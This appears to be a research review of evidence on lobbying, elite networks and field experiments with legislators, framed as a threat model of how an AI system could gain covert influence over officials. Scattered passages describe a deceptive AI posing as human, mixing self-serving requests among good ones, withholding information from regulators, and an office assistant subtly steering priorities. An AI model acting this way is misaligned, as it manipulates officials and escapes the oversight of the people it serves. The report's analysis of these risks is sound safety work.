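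They then compared two explanations for why Epstein's contacts mattered. They found no relationship between incidents and how much the contacts increased a company's centrality, meaning its connections to companies that are themselves well connected. But a company had more incidents when the companies with which it shared directors had more of Epstein's contacts on their boards, even after accounting for its own contacts. An increase of one standard deviation in this exposure, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 0.24 more incidents a year. Gertsberg and colleagues call this norm contagion, meaning that tolerance for questionable conduct spreads from board to board.

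The main problem with this argument is selection. Epstein's contacts were already unusual people, and directors who took part in the World Economic Forum's Davos meetings were considerably more likely to be among them. Comparing each company with its own past removes constant differences, such as long-standing culture, but it cannot rule out that a company's standards slipped and that it then recruited directors who were comfortable with that. Trouble may also have come before the contact, since in some of the emails people ask Epstein for advice on lawsuits and bad publicity. Nobody observed the norms themselves, and boards that share directors may resemble each other for many reasons.

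Gertsberg and colleagues get around part of this problem by studying sudden deaths, which remove directors for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. Companies had fewer incidents in total, and fewer involving employees, two to five years after the sudden death of a director who had been in frequent contact with Epstein. Governance incidents did not clearly fall. There were few such deaths, and the researchers interpret the result cautiously. Comparing these deaths with those of directors who had no contact with Epstein would make the test stronger.

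If norm contagion is real, it is a kind of influence that network maps miss. An AI correspondent that gave a few directors bad legal or ethical advice could affect boards it had never written to, without making any introductions. The evidence is suggestive at best, and it comes from the case of a man whose contacts could meet him in person.

### What the emails cannot show

*The Economist* analysed Epstein's emails with the team behind Jmail, a website for browsing them. According to FlowingData, most of the email was with staff and business partners. A quarter of his most frequent contacts outside his staff have a Wikipedia page, and at least 18 people he exchanged emails with were current or former billionaires. Most exchanges had similar numbers of messages in each direction, so his prominent contacts were usually writing back. One exception was a person who seldom answered his many emails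 but was willing to meet him several times, so counting replies would greatly understate that relationship.

Of the 2,338 directors who had any contact with Epstein, 743 had a documented meeting. He may have met or telephoned others without leaving a record, so the documents don't show that he cultivated the remaining two-thirds in writing alone. Most of the 2,338 also appear in only a few documents, which is too little contact to count as cultivation. The directors with frequent contact are more relevant, but nobody has separated the effect of Epstein's messages on those relationships from the effect of everything else he offered.

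In *Jeffrey Epstein as Middleman*, the economist Loury draws on reporting by DropSite News to describe how Epstein offered people introductions, dinners, places to stay, help with travel and money for business ventures. He often asked for nothing specific in return. In Loury's account, Epstein's power came from remembering who owed what to whom, and from a widespread belief that future opportunities would come through him. Each favour seemed minor to the person who accepted it, so nobody had to judge the whole relationship. Loury is interpreting other people's reporting and does not test this explanation against others.

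An AI correspondent would remember every favour and could do some in writing, such as research, drafting or an introduction, but it could not host a dinner. If its principal supplied money, the money could account for much of its influence. Epstein's crimes also make the case a poor model. The files generally cannot show what a given contact knew, or whether fear of exposure kept anyone from breaking off contact. The case shows that one outsider can stay in touch with hundreds of influential people for years with email as one of his main tools, but not that email would have been enough.

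The Epstein case gives some idea of how much of such a network can go unnoticed. In the two weeks after the January release, news coverage linked some S&P 500 companies to Epstein, and their shares lost about 3.7% over three trading days relative to those of other companies. The documents showed links to more than four times as many S&P 500 companies as the news searches found. Each director knew about their own emails, but outsiders could see the overall pattern only after a government release and a computer search of over a million documents.

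### An empty centre and a shared contact

Heinz and his co-authors found no central broker in four fields of American policy, while Gertsberg and colleagues found that one outsider had contacts on the boards of more than half of 247 large companies. Part of this contradiction comes from how the two studies defined a link. Heinz's team looked for people whom both sides of a dispute dealt with over policy. Gertsberg's team linked two companies whenever each had a director in touch with the outsider. Under that rule, a congressional aide who exchanged emails with every lobbyist would have linked them all to one another, and Heinz's team would not have found an empty centre.

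Some of the difference is probably real, though. Lobbyists on opposite sides of a farm bill have good reason to distrust a go-between who might favour the other side. A bank director and a software director usually have no dispute to mediate, and each can accept private help without asking who else receives it. An AI correspondent would meet less suspicion if it did favours for people in unrelated institutions than if it offered to broker a deal between known opponents. But once it tried to use those contacts to change a contested policy, some of them would be on opposite sides, and it would have the same difficulty as the government agencies Fernandez and Gould studied.

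## Lobbying records: what access is worth and who gets it

Lobbyists maintain relationships with decision makers for a living, and US law requires them to report what their clients pay. These payments give some idea of what knowing a decision maker is worth, but they can't show what the decision maker did as a result.

### What lobbyists have to report

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm files a quarterly report on each client. The report lists the client, the lobbyists, the amount the client paid, and the issues and bills the lobbyists worked on. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reviews economists' research using these reports, which cover more than $3 billion of spending a year. Researchers match the lobbyists' names to other records, such as employment histories or campaign donations, to work out whom each lobbyist probably knows. They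 then compare the fees of lobbyists with and without a certain connection, or follow one lobbyist's income before and after a connection ends.

The reports do not list which politicians a lobbyist contacted or what they discussed. Someone who spends a fifth or less of their working time lobbying for a client doesn't count as a lobbyist. A friend who advises a senator for free doesn't appear in the data, and an AI correspondent without a paying client probably wouldn't either.

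Fees are also a poor measure of influence. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that many clients want to stop a change, so their success leaves the law as it was. They describe one of the few attempts to measure lobbying's effect on legislation, the economist Karam Kang's study of 538 energy proposals from a single Congress. Only 1% of the proposals that nobody lobbied on became law, compared with 24% of those that drew lobbying from at least two interest groups. But interest groups may choose to lobby on proposals that already have a good chance of passing. In Kang's model, which accounts for these choices, lobbying changed a proposal's chance of enactment by less than half a percentage point, compared with an average chance of 8%. Lobbying was still profitable in the model because the average policy was worth more than $500 million. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that both the small effect and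 the high value may reflect flaws in the model.

### What a connection is worth

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger if the senator was senior or sat on powerful committees.

The timing suggests that clients had been paying for the connection to the senator. A lobbyist still understands health insurance a week after the senator leaves office. If clients had wanted only that knowledge, revenue should have stayed steady or declined slowly as the knowledge went out of date. The loss also depended on the senator's committees, which a bad election for the whole party wouldn't easily explain, since it could reduce the income of every lobbyist from that party.

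However, some expertise also loses its value when a senator leaves, such as a former aide's knowledge of which arguments appeal to that senator. We can't tell from the drop in revenue how much clients were paying for such knowledge and how much for trust or friendship. The difference matters for AI because an AI agent could learn a good deal about a senator's thinking from speeches and votes, but studying them would not give it the relationship that an aide builds over ten years of working with the senator. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so most of what they sold did not depend on that one senator.

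Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008 to compare connections with expertise. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists were more likely than others to follow the politician and start working on defence. The pattern was stronger among lobbyists who weren't specialists, and it disappeared when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to opposite parties.

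Clients paid for both connections and expertise, but more for connections. Having at least one lobbyist with a relevant connection was associated with an 8–10% higher fee, and having a relevant specialist with a 3–5% higher fee. Bertrand and colleagues put the value of a connection at more than $116,000 a year. Lobbyists with ties to a party also earned more when that party was in power. Specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue, because other lobbyists started working on it. This suggests that expertise was fairly easy to replace even before AI could supply it. If AI makes expertise cheaper, clients may spend a larger share of their money on connections.

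Expertise seemed to help lobbyists connect with politicians from the other party. About 26% of the specialists connected to an average politician came from the opposite party, compared with 17% of the nonspecialists. Politicians may be more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject, which could help an AI correspondent that has knowledge but no political connections. But specialists from the opposite party made up less than 8% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while nonspecialists from the politician's own party made up 59%. Donations are also an imperfect measure of relationships, since people donate to politicians they have never met.

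In *Cashing In On Connections*, the political scientist Joshua McCrain measured lobbyists' relationships with congressional staff, who often decide what reaches a legislator. For each staffer-turned-lobbyist, McCrain counted every past colleague from a congressional office who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the new job. An increase from 70 to 128 such ties predicted $155,000 more revenue a year, or about $2,700 per tie. People with many former colleagues may also have had better jobs or more talent, so an extra tie would not necessarily earn a lobbyist that much. McCrain's published article, *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), concludes that these ties are the main reason former staffers are worth more than other lobbyists.

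Access may depend on the jobs staff hope to get as well as the jobs lobbyists used to hold in Congress. *Exit Strategy*, another study of congressional staff, found that offices employing people who later became lobbyists gave lobbying firms more access. Staff who hope to work for a lobbying firm have a reason to help it. An AI agent has no past career in Congress and no job to offer, although its principal might have both.

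*Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (2025) argues that a politician with little formal power can be a very valuable contact if colleagues who can block a bill listen to that politician. Such a politician may also get less mail than a committee chair, and so be easier for a stranger to reach.

### Emails, meetings and dinners

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires lobbyists for foreign governments and companies to report much more, including whom they contacted, when, how and why. *Foreign Lobbying in the U.S.*, by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, analyses nearly 130,000 activities that lobbyists reported for 2022 and 2023. It counts more than 102,000 emails and about 2,500 text-message exchanges, compared with roughly 8,700 meetings in person, 7,300 phone calls and 2,100 video or other virtual meetings. About 85% of these contacts were in writing,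 the medium in which an AI agent works best.

But the number of emails is a poor measure of their effect. Many emails are sent only to arrange something else. One firm, Brownstein, reported 107 activities that were just requesting and arranging dinners, many of them between members of Congress and the Saudi ambassador. Almost half of all the activities were aimed at people outside Congress, such as officials, journalists and academics. BGR Group reported the most activities, but Akin Gump had the most in-person meetings.

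Heavy lobbying can also be a sign that decision makers already agree. Lobbyists for Ukraine reported 13,601 activities, the second-highest number for any country, at a time when both parties broadly supported military aid. The Quincy Institute thinks they were probably lobbying people who already agreed with them. Lobbyists also describe their contacts vaguely. More than 90% of the entries for the Democratic Republic of Congo consist of the word "update". A single senator can appear under five or more versions of their name, which makes it hard to count how often lobbyists contacted a particular office.

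Some written contact probably depends on an existing relationship. In 2023 a senator introduced two bills that would have ended tax breaks for the PGA Tour, a golf organisation, and for Saudi Arabia's investment fund. Brownstein's lobbyists discussed the bills with four other senators by text. An AI could write the same texts, but a senator is unlikely to answer a stranger's text about a tax bill. Neither bill passed, though nobody knows whether the texts contributed.

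The best record of how lobbying contact changes over time comes from South Korea's campaign for a free trade agreement with the United States. *Dynamic lobbying* (You, 2023) uses ten years of lobbyists' reports on the agreement. The lobbyists contacted a wide range of politicians, but the timing, frequency and form of contact depended on each politician's institutional position. This makes sense if different politicians matter at different stages. A committee chair can stop a bill early on, while an ordinary member may matter only when the final vote is close. If an AI system cultivated one legislator for years, the decision might rest with someone else by the end.

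Late in that campaign, South Korea hired Akin Gump. According to Roll Call's *Lobbyists Ready for Fight Over South Korean Trade Pact* (2010), the firm proposed a fee of $50,000 a month and assigned two former members of Congress, one from each party. It promised meetings with leaders in the White House and Congress "through both social and official channels" and planned an "echo chamber" of national security experts who would all call for quick ratification. An AI could draft the experts' articles for almost nothing, but it would still have to find experts willing to sign them.

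The dissertation *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014) examined more than 600,000 lobbying reports and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills took place after Congress had passed them. Laws often leave details to government agencies, and companies lobby over how the agencies fill them in. This stage may suit an AI correspondent better than a vote in Congress, because the questions are technical, the public pays less attention, and a few officials may settle the wording.

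You also studied campaign donations with Kang, using foreign agents' reports. Politicians had more contact with lobbyists who had donated to them, but past donations predicted contact much better than current ones. Only about 4% of contacts came within 30 days of a donation, and You and Kang found no evidence that such well-timed donations helped lobbyists gain access in the first place. This pattern fits a long relationship better than a series of purchases. It suggests only slightly better prospects for an AI without money, since years of donations may have helped form the relationship.

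These records show that clients value access, but not why busy politicians grant it. Randomised experiments can test some of the possible reasons. Three theories differ on what an AI would need to offer to gain access.

### Free labour for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste of effort if they were buying votes or changing minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labour. Legislators care about many issues and never have enough time or staff to work on them all. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply research, draft speeches and amendments, and find out which colleagues are wavering.

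In a simplified version of the model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort, e, between progress on the lobbyist's issue, P_a, and progress on all other issues, P_o:

P_a + P_o = e

Suppose a clean air lobbyist saves a legislator's office 10 hours by writing a speech. If the office spends 20% of its time on clean air and keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, the lobbyist's cause gets 2 of those hours. An ally's office that already spends 60% of its time on clean air would give the cause 6 hours, so lobbyists gain the most by helping their strongest allies.

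Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the lobbyist does more work the more the office does. If the lobbyist adds m hours for every hour the office spends on the issue, the budget becomes

P_a / (1 + m) + P_o = e

With m = 1, the office's 20 hours produce 40 hours' worth of progress on clean air. The office may also move staff from other issues to take advantage of the offer, which would leave those issues with less attention even though the legislator's beliefs haven't changed.

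This counts as influence because the contact has changed what the legislator does. Nobody has lied or offered a bribe, and the legislator probably feels grateful. Hall and Deardorff call the result a paradox: representation is compromised even though no individual representative is. The legislature gives more attention to groups that can afford to help than to those that can't.

The model also predicts that lobbyists will favour productive offices, such as those of committee chairs, and will leave opponents alone. It predicts that they will try to change a legislator's mind only when the legislator has weak views, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. Groups with no money to donate can still get access if their research is useful. Hall and Deardorff built the theory to explain patterns that researchers had already found, so its fit with those patterns is only moderate support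 for it.

AI can now do much of this work cheaply. An AI correspondent could send a sympathetic legislator a well-researched amendment overnight and answer questions about it the next morning. It would have more trouble finding out which of the legislator's colleagues were wavering, since lobbyists learn this from people who trust them. Its help would also be worth less to an office that already had an assistant able to do the same research. In Ellis and Groll's model, from *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, policymakers deliberately get lobbyists to do work for them, so an office might use an AI correspondent's research for years and give nothing back.

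An office assistant could have a larger effect without recommending anything. If it did excellent work on some issues and mediocre work on others, staff would get more done on the first group and might gradually spend more time on it. The office's priorities would shift, as they do under a matching grant, without any manipulative message for anyone to notice. To detect this, the office would have to compare the quality of the assistant's work across subjects.

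Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell what a lobbyist wants. This is usually easy, because interest groups publish their positions and testify in public, and a lobbyist who lies to legislators may never work with them again. The assumption is much less safe for an AI, because its stated goal may not be its real one, and its record of past behaviour may be short or come from an older version of the system.

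Even honest help may be incomplete. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who needs a regulator's approval. Informing the regulator better helps both of them at first, because more mutually beneficial policies get through. Beyond a certain point, more knowledge helps the regulator but hurts the proposer. A lobbyist therefore has a reason to stop teaching a regulator at that point. An AI with its own aims would have the same reason, and the regulator might remember only how helpful the AI had been.

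### Gatekeepers who turn clients away

*Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* (Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different shortage, politicians' lack of time to check whether each requested favour would benefit them. A lobbyist can check requests for them and bring only the good ones, but this works only if the politician believes that the lobbyist rejects the rest.

In their model, an interest group wants a favour whose merits the politician doesn't know. The politician can investigate, which takes time, or rely on whether a lobbyist was willing to support the request. Suppose merits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the politician benefits only from granting requests that score at least 60. The average request scores 50, so without more information the politician refuses. If a lobbyist brings only requests above 30, those requests average 65, and a politician with no time to investigate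 does best to grant them all.

In this example, three in seven of the granted requests would still be bad for the politician, so a lobbyist who is selective enough doesn't have to be strictly honest. A deceptive AI could do the same by making mostly good requests and occasionally adding one that served its own aims. But if the lobbyist brings every request above 10, the average falls to 55 and the politician stops granting them on trust.

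In the model, a lobbyist cares about δ_L × U_L + t, where t is profit, U_L is how much the lobbyist likes the policy outcome, and δ_L is the weight the lobbyist gives to that outcome. If δ_L is zero, the lobbyist cares only about money and, because every extra client pays a fee, is tempted to represent anyone. A lobbyist who shares the politician's goals will turn down bad requests more readily, which makes the lobbyist more credible and therefore more profitable, despite the forgone fees.

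Hirsch and colleagues tested the theory with foreign agents' reports from two Congresses (2007 to 2010). Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians whose political views they shared, and charged more for contacting them. Among lobbyists and politicians who were in contact, pairs with closer views met on behalf of fewer clients. This last result is the most informative, because a lobbyist who only sold access to friends should have brought those friends as many clients as possible. But it is a correlation, and lobbyists with high fees may have fewer clients for other reasons.

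An AI can check the merits of a request quickly, which could strengthen or weaken an AI correspondent's position. A politician relies on a lobbyist's judgement because investigating takes time. If an AI assistant in the politician's office can investigate a request in a few minutes, the politician has less need for outsiders to vouch for it. The assistant then becomes the gatekeeper, and if its standards differ from the politician's, it can let through requests that the politician would have refused, like the lobbyist in the example above.

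An AI correspondent would also find it hard to prove that it was selective. A lobbyist loses a fee by refusing a client and may lose a career by misleading a senator. An AI correspondent that charges nothing gives up no income when it stays silent, and if it can change its name, it has no career to lose. A lobbying firm that lends its name to an agent would have to restrain it, because an agent that can contact every office about every client could easily waste the trust that the firm's lobbyists have built.

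### Finding out what a politician wants

Hall and Deardorff assume that lobbyists know who their allies are. *Learning by lobbying* (Awad, Judd and Riquelme, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, an interest group doesn't know whether a politician is an ally or an opponent on some issue, because speeches and votes don't always reveal what politicians think. The group offers a menu of deals, each combining a policy change with some amount of political support. An ally should accept a large policy change in return for little support, while an opponent will want more support. The group learns from the politician's choice which type it is dealing with, and it can make better offers next time.

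Politicians can anticipate this. An ally who accepts a modest offer today will get only modest offers from then on, so the ally has a reason to act like an opponent. The group may therefore have to offer overly generous terms at first to learn who its allies are. Awad and colleagues predict that new politicians will receive more varied offers than veterans, and that politicians in safe seats will often get surprisingly generous ones early in their careers, because they have more future deals to protect. Learning who is an ally is worth less to the group when many other people can veto a policy. These predictions come from a mathematical model, and lobbying data might not support them.

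Memory would help an AI in lobbying, as it would in brokering. A lobbying firm may lose much of what it knows about a politician when the lobbyist who dealt with them leaves. An AI agent could notice, after twenty years of replies, that a legislator who always talked about jobs had only acted on bills about energy prices. It could also test more small variations in its approach than a human lobbyist has time for.

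However, a reply is weaker evidence than an accepted deal. A politician loses nothing by telling a friendly correspondent that its proposal is interesting, and many politicians say this to everyone. In the model, the politician's choice is informative because the group offers real political support. An AI without money, voters or an endorsement has little such support to offer. It could offer work instead, for example by proposing three differently worded amendments and seeing which one the office asks it to develop. That answer would be more credible because the office would be spending its own time on it.

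An office assistant might learn the same things without testing anyone. It could see which drafts a politician rejected and which concessions they were prepared to make, and politicians have little reason to bluff their own assistant. Those records would be very valuable to a lobbyist. A politician who suspected that they could leak might start hiding their real views from the assistant too, and would then get worse advice.

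## Field experiments on legislators and their staff

Lobbyists choose whom to contact, so it is hard to tell from lobbying records what a contact changed. To measure this, political scientists randomly choose which officials receive a letter, an invitation or a briefing, then compare them with officials who received nothing. They have run dozens of these experiments, mostly in the United States. The experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about getting a reply or a meeting, a little about changing a legislator's position, and almost none about the steps in between, where an official comes to trust and rely on someone.

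### Getting an answer

*How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) combined 41 experiments in which researchers wrote to officials as constituents. The average reply rate was 53%, with single experiments ranging from 19% to 79%. In the 19 experiments that also graded the replies, about 45% of messages received a good one.

This may be less promising for an AI correspondent than it looks, because 34 of the 41 experiments used requests for a service, such as help with registering to vote. An office can answer such a request in two lines and never write again. Costa's main analysis found no clear difference between service requests and messages about policy. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between studies, found that the response rate was 25 percentage points higher for service requests. Because so few experiments used policy messages, either result could be wrong.

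Elected officials were 18 percentage points less likely to reply than unelected ones, so a regulator may be easier to reach than a legislator. Writers from ethnic minorities were almost 10 percentage points less likely to get a reply than other writers. An AI posing as a human could exploit this prejudice by using a name associated with the ethnic majority.

Staff often answer legislators' email, so a correspondent that gets a reply from a legislator's office may have reached only a staff member. In the four email experiments of *Do public officials exhibit social class biases when they handle casework?*, the reply rate was 65% among North Carolina legislators and 10% in the experiment with the lowest rate. The researchers had expected lower rates in local government, where fewer officials have staff to help with email.

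Shortly before Germany's 2021 election, Köhler and May (2025), in *Politicians' email communication with voters*, wrote to 1,554 candidates, posing as school students who were about to vote for the first time. They asked about dual citizenship and gave their own views on it. Candidates put more effort into their replies when they disagreed with the student. But they were competing for votes at the time, so they may not respond the same way to an AI, which can't vote.

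Offices respond much less to strangers who offer information than to constituents who ask for help. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues used a university account to email 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma and offer them advice. About 19% of the legislators or their staff opened the first email, 3% clicked through to a one-page brief, and 16 offices asked for advice. The tracking software misses some openings, but the researchers can't have missed many requests for advice, because those came by email or phone.

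Some of the emails mentioned economic costs in the subject line. Among Democrats, 28% opened this version and 19% opened one with national figures and no costs. The subject line made no difference among Republicans. The researchers assigned whole states to each version, so some of the gap may reflect differences between states. An AI agent could test thousands of subject lines, but this might not help it much, because the version that more people opened did not lead more people to read the brief or ask for advice.

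### Letters from an early language model

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by a machine. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote new letters using these as examples. A program then sent about 7,200 legislators 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3.

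Legislators answered GPT-3's letters only about two percentage points less often than the students' letters. Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, but about four points lower for GPT-3's letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of GPT-3's letters contained obvious mistakes. One described its writer, Rebecca Johnson, as "a single father raising a daughter", and at least one legislator noticed the mistake.

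Current models rarely make mistakes like that, so an AI should no longer lose many replies because of poor writing. But officials now know that AI can write such letters, and may trust all their mail less. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on officials with a newer model. A follow-up project described by the Social Science Research Council plans to survey ordinary Americans about whether AI-written mail makes them less willing to contact politicians.

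In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe writes that some legislators already report long exchanges with constituents who answer every message with another polished essay of several thousand words. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that an official may come to recognise AI writing over a long exchange even when a single letter looks normal. That would make it harder for an AI to hide what it is while cultivating a relationship, since doing so requires many letters.

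Kreps and Kriner measured replies, which don't show that a letter influenced anyone. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators showed no interest in learning what the public thought. If that is typical, legislators could reply to thousands of fake letters without changing how they vote.

### Getting a meeting

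Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied requests for meetings with members of the US House of Representatives. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that supported a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed the offices of 191 representatives, all from the same party, who had not yet formally signed on as cosponsors. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members.

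All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO told only some of the offices. It described the members as "local campaign donors" in emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" in emails to the other 127. It did not claim in any email that they had donated to the representative it was contacting. If an office didn't answer, CREDO wrote only once more.

| Who attended the meeting | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
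|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The representative or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The second row compares eight of 64 offices with three of 127. These numbers are small, but if the label had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence for representatives alone is weaker, as the equivalent probability is 7%. The label made little difference to whether a group got a meeting, and mostly affected the seniority of the person they met.

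One or two emails therefore got some kind of meeting almost half the time. But the emails came from a known organisation and offered a meeting with a dozen voters. An AI agent working openly for such an organisation could send the same emails, while an AI correspondent acting on its own has no voters to bring. Even at the rate for constituents, writing to all twenty members of a committee would produce, on average, about half a meeting with a member or chief of staff, and at the rate for donors, two or three.

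The researchers say in *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a summary of the study, that they can't be sure why the word "donor" worked. Offices may have hoped for donations, assumed that donors knew more about policy, or taken the word as a veiled threat. What an AI would need to be treated like a donor depends on the reason. It could offer expertise by itself, but it would need a principal with money to offer donations.

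The study also could not show whether better access led to influence. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of the offices that eventually supported it had never answered CREDO's emails.

### Dinner with a lobbyist

The clearest success in changing public positions came from meetings over a meal. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm in California and randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet at the Capitol and another to meet in a restaurant, and did not contact the third. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator to support a state policy and post about it on social media.

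Legislators in the restaurant group expressed support more than 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups, according to the researchers' account in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. Meetings at the Capitol had no such effect. The lobbyist met "the legislator or staffer", so some of the dinner guests were aides, but the study always measured what the legislator said in public.

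*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) gives a different account of the same experiment, in which the lobbyist met staff and the effect was 12 points. The larger figure may cover only the offices that accepted the invitation, and the smaller one everyone the firm invited, but neither account includes this explanation. California has 120 legislators, or about 40 per group, so the larger estimate corresponds to roughly ten extra supporters and the smaller to roughly five.

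The dinners worked best on legislators whose views were already close to the interest group's, and worst on those whose views were furthest away. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help their allies do more. The dinners may have led sympathetic legislators to speak up without changing anyone's mind.

Grose and colleagues suggest that people are in a better mood at dinner, have more time to get to know each other and face fewer interruptions. They also think asking a legislator to give up time in the office signals that the request is important and that both sides are committed to the discussion. An AI could write friendly messages at any hour, but a politician gives up very little by reading one. The experiment did not separate these explanations, so it's hard to say how much of the effect such messages could reproduce.

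### The same briefing from a lobbyist and a staffer

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 to test whether lobbyists change legislators' positions by giving them information. They worked with three lobbyists who already had relationships in the legislature they lobbied.

The first experiment involved 81 of the 99 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and interviewed some of its members on a local television show. He briefed 24 randomly assigned legislators in person, each on four randomly chosen bills. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to 29 others. Camp and colleagues then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills.

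The other three experiments were in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed nearly every legislator about student aid and building grants. In the second and third, the lobbyists asked everyone to tweet in support but included a one-page research report for only some, so these experiments tested the report and not the contact itself. In the fourth, the control group heard nothing from the lobbyist.

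| Experiment | Who gave the information, and how | Support in control group | Support after contact | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veterans' advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 1 | Caucus staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (3.1) |
| 2 | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3 | College lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
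| 4 | Trade association president, by email | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The lobbyists' information had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and a result within about two standard errors of zero could easily occur even if there were no effect. The second and third experiments were precise enough that an effect as large as 12 points is very unlikely. The fourth is less informative because nobody in either group tweeted.

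After Camp and colleagues adjusted for differences between bills, the estimated effect of the staffer's briefing was 4 points, with a plausible range from about −2 to 10. The raw difference from the control group was more than 10 points, but two bills that were popular anyway happened to come up unusually often among those the staffer presented. Camp and colleagues conclude that the briefing was influential, but this experiment alone can't rule out that it had no effect.

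The comparison between the staffer and the advocate is also uncertain. Their adjusted effects differ by about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 if the two estimates are independent. The experiment used only one staffer and one advocate, so it would give the same result if the staffer was better at explaining bills and legislators did not care who employed him.

An earlier experiment with a similar result makes the staffer's effect more believable. Zelizer had tested briefings by the same staffer in the same legislature a year before and found that they raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. But as Camp and colleagues describe it, that study tested only the staffer, so it doesn't support the claim that the same briefings fail when they come from a lobbyist. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer also studied how legislators learn about bills by taking cues from others and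 discussing proposals in groups.

Camp and colleagues consider several reasons why the lobbyists failed. Some legislators may never have seen the emails, although some offices clearly did. Many sent form letters thanking the lobbyist for "sharing your views", and one legislator wrote personally to offer his support. The bills were also nearly finished, and lobbyists may have more effect while a bill is still being drafted. Finally, so many people try to influence legislators that most attempts have to fail.

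Phone calls may do no better than emails. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Across several of these studies, officials seem to pay more attention to people who can vote for them, give money or work alongside them than to people who offer only knowledge.

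### A year of emails

Most of these experiments involved one or two contacts, but Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested repeated contact in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*. From spring 2020 to March 2021, they sent legislators on state health committees, and their staff, up to 75 emails with short summaries of research on the pandemic and related problems. About 3,000 legislators received the emails and about 1,000 did not. Each email came from a named researcher, who answered any questions and was available to meet.

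Legislators who received the emails published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research, with a plausible range from 4% to 48%. The absolute effect was small, about 800 extra posts from the whole group over 16 months. Around 70% of the legislators in the study never published such a post. The researchers counted the posts using a list of key phrases, and did not check whether the posts used the research accurately or whether anyone's position had changed.

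Even so, this is the best evidence that unsolicited email can have some effect on what politicians do. The emails probably worked mostly through the material and not through personal relationships. They came from many different researchers, and each mailing led on average to about two substantive exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. If that average held for all 75 mailings, there were about 150 such exchanges among 3,000 offices.

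The senders also had advantages that an AI correspondent would lack. They were academics, whom legislators tend to trust more than advocacy groups. They knew which topics were timely because a related programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, asks legislative staff what they need and introduces them to suitable researchers. In an early trial of that programme in Congress, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. Offices may be much more willing to use help they have asked for.

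An AI agent could write all 75 summaries in an afternoon and adapt each one to the legislator's district. It could also use the same name throughout, so that the legislator got to know a single correspondent. The experiment found a small effect on vocabulary, but we can't tell from it whether this approach would also build trust.

### Why office assistants look more dangerous

The experiments suggest that an AI system would probably gain more influence as an office assistant than by emailing legislators. Unsolicited emails rarely led to anything important. Dinners and a trusted insider did better, and although an AI assistant can't go to dinner, it does work inside the office.

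Part of this conclusion is well supported. Strangers often failed at the early steps, which an assistant skips. The assistant would have this advantage even if the staffer in the southern legislature had achieved nothing.

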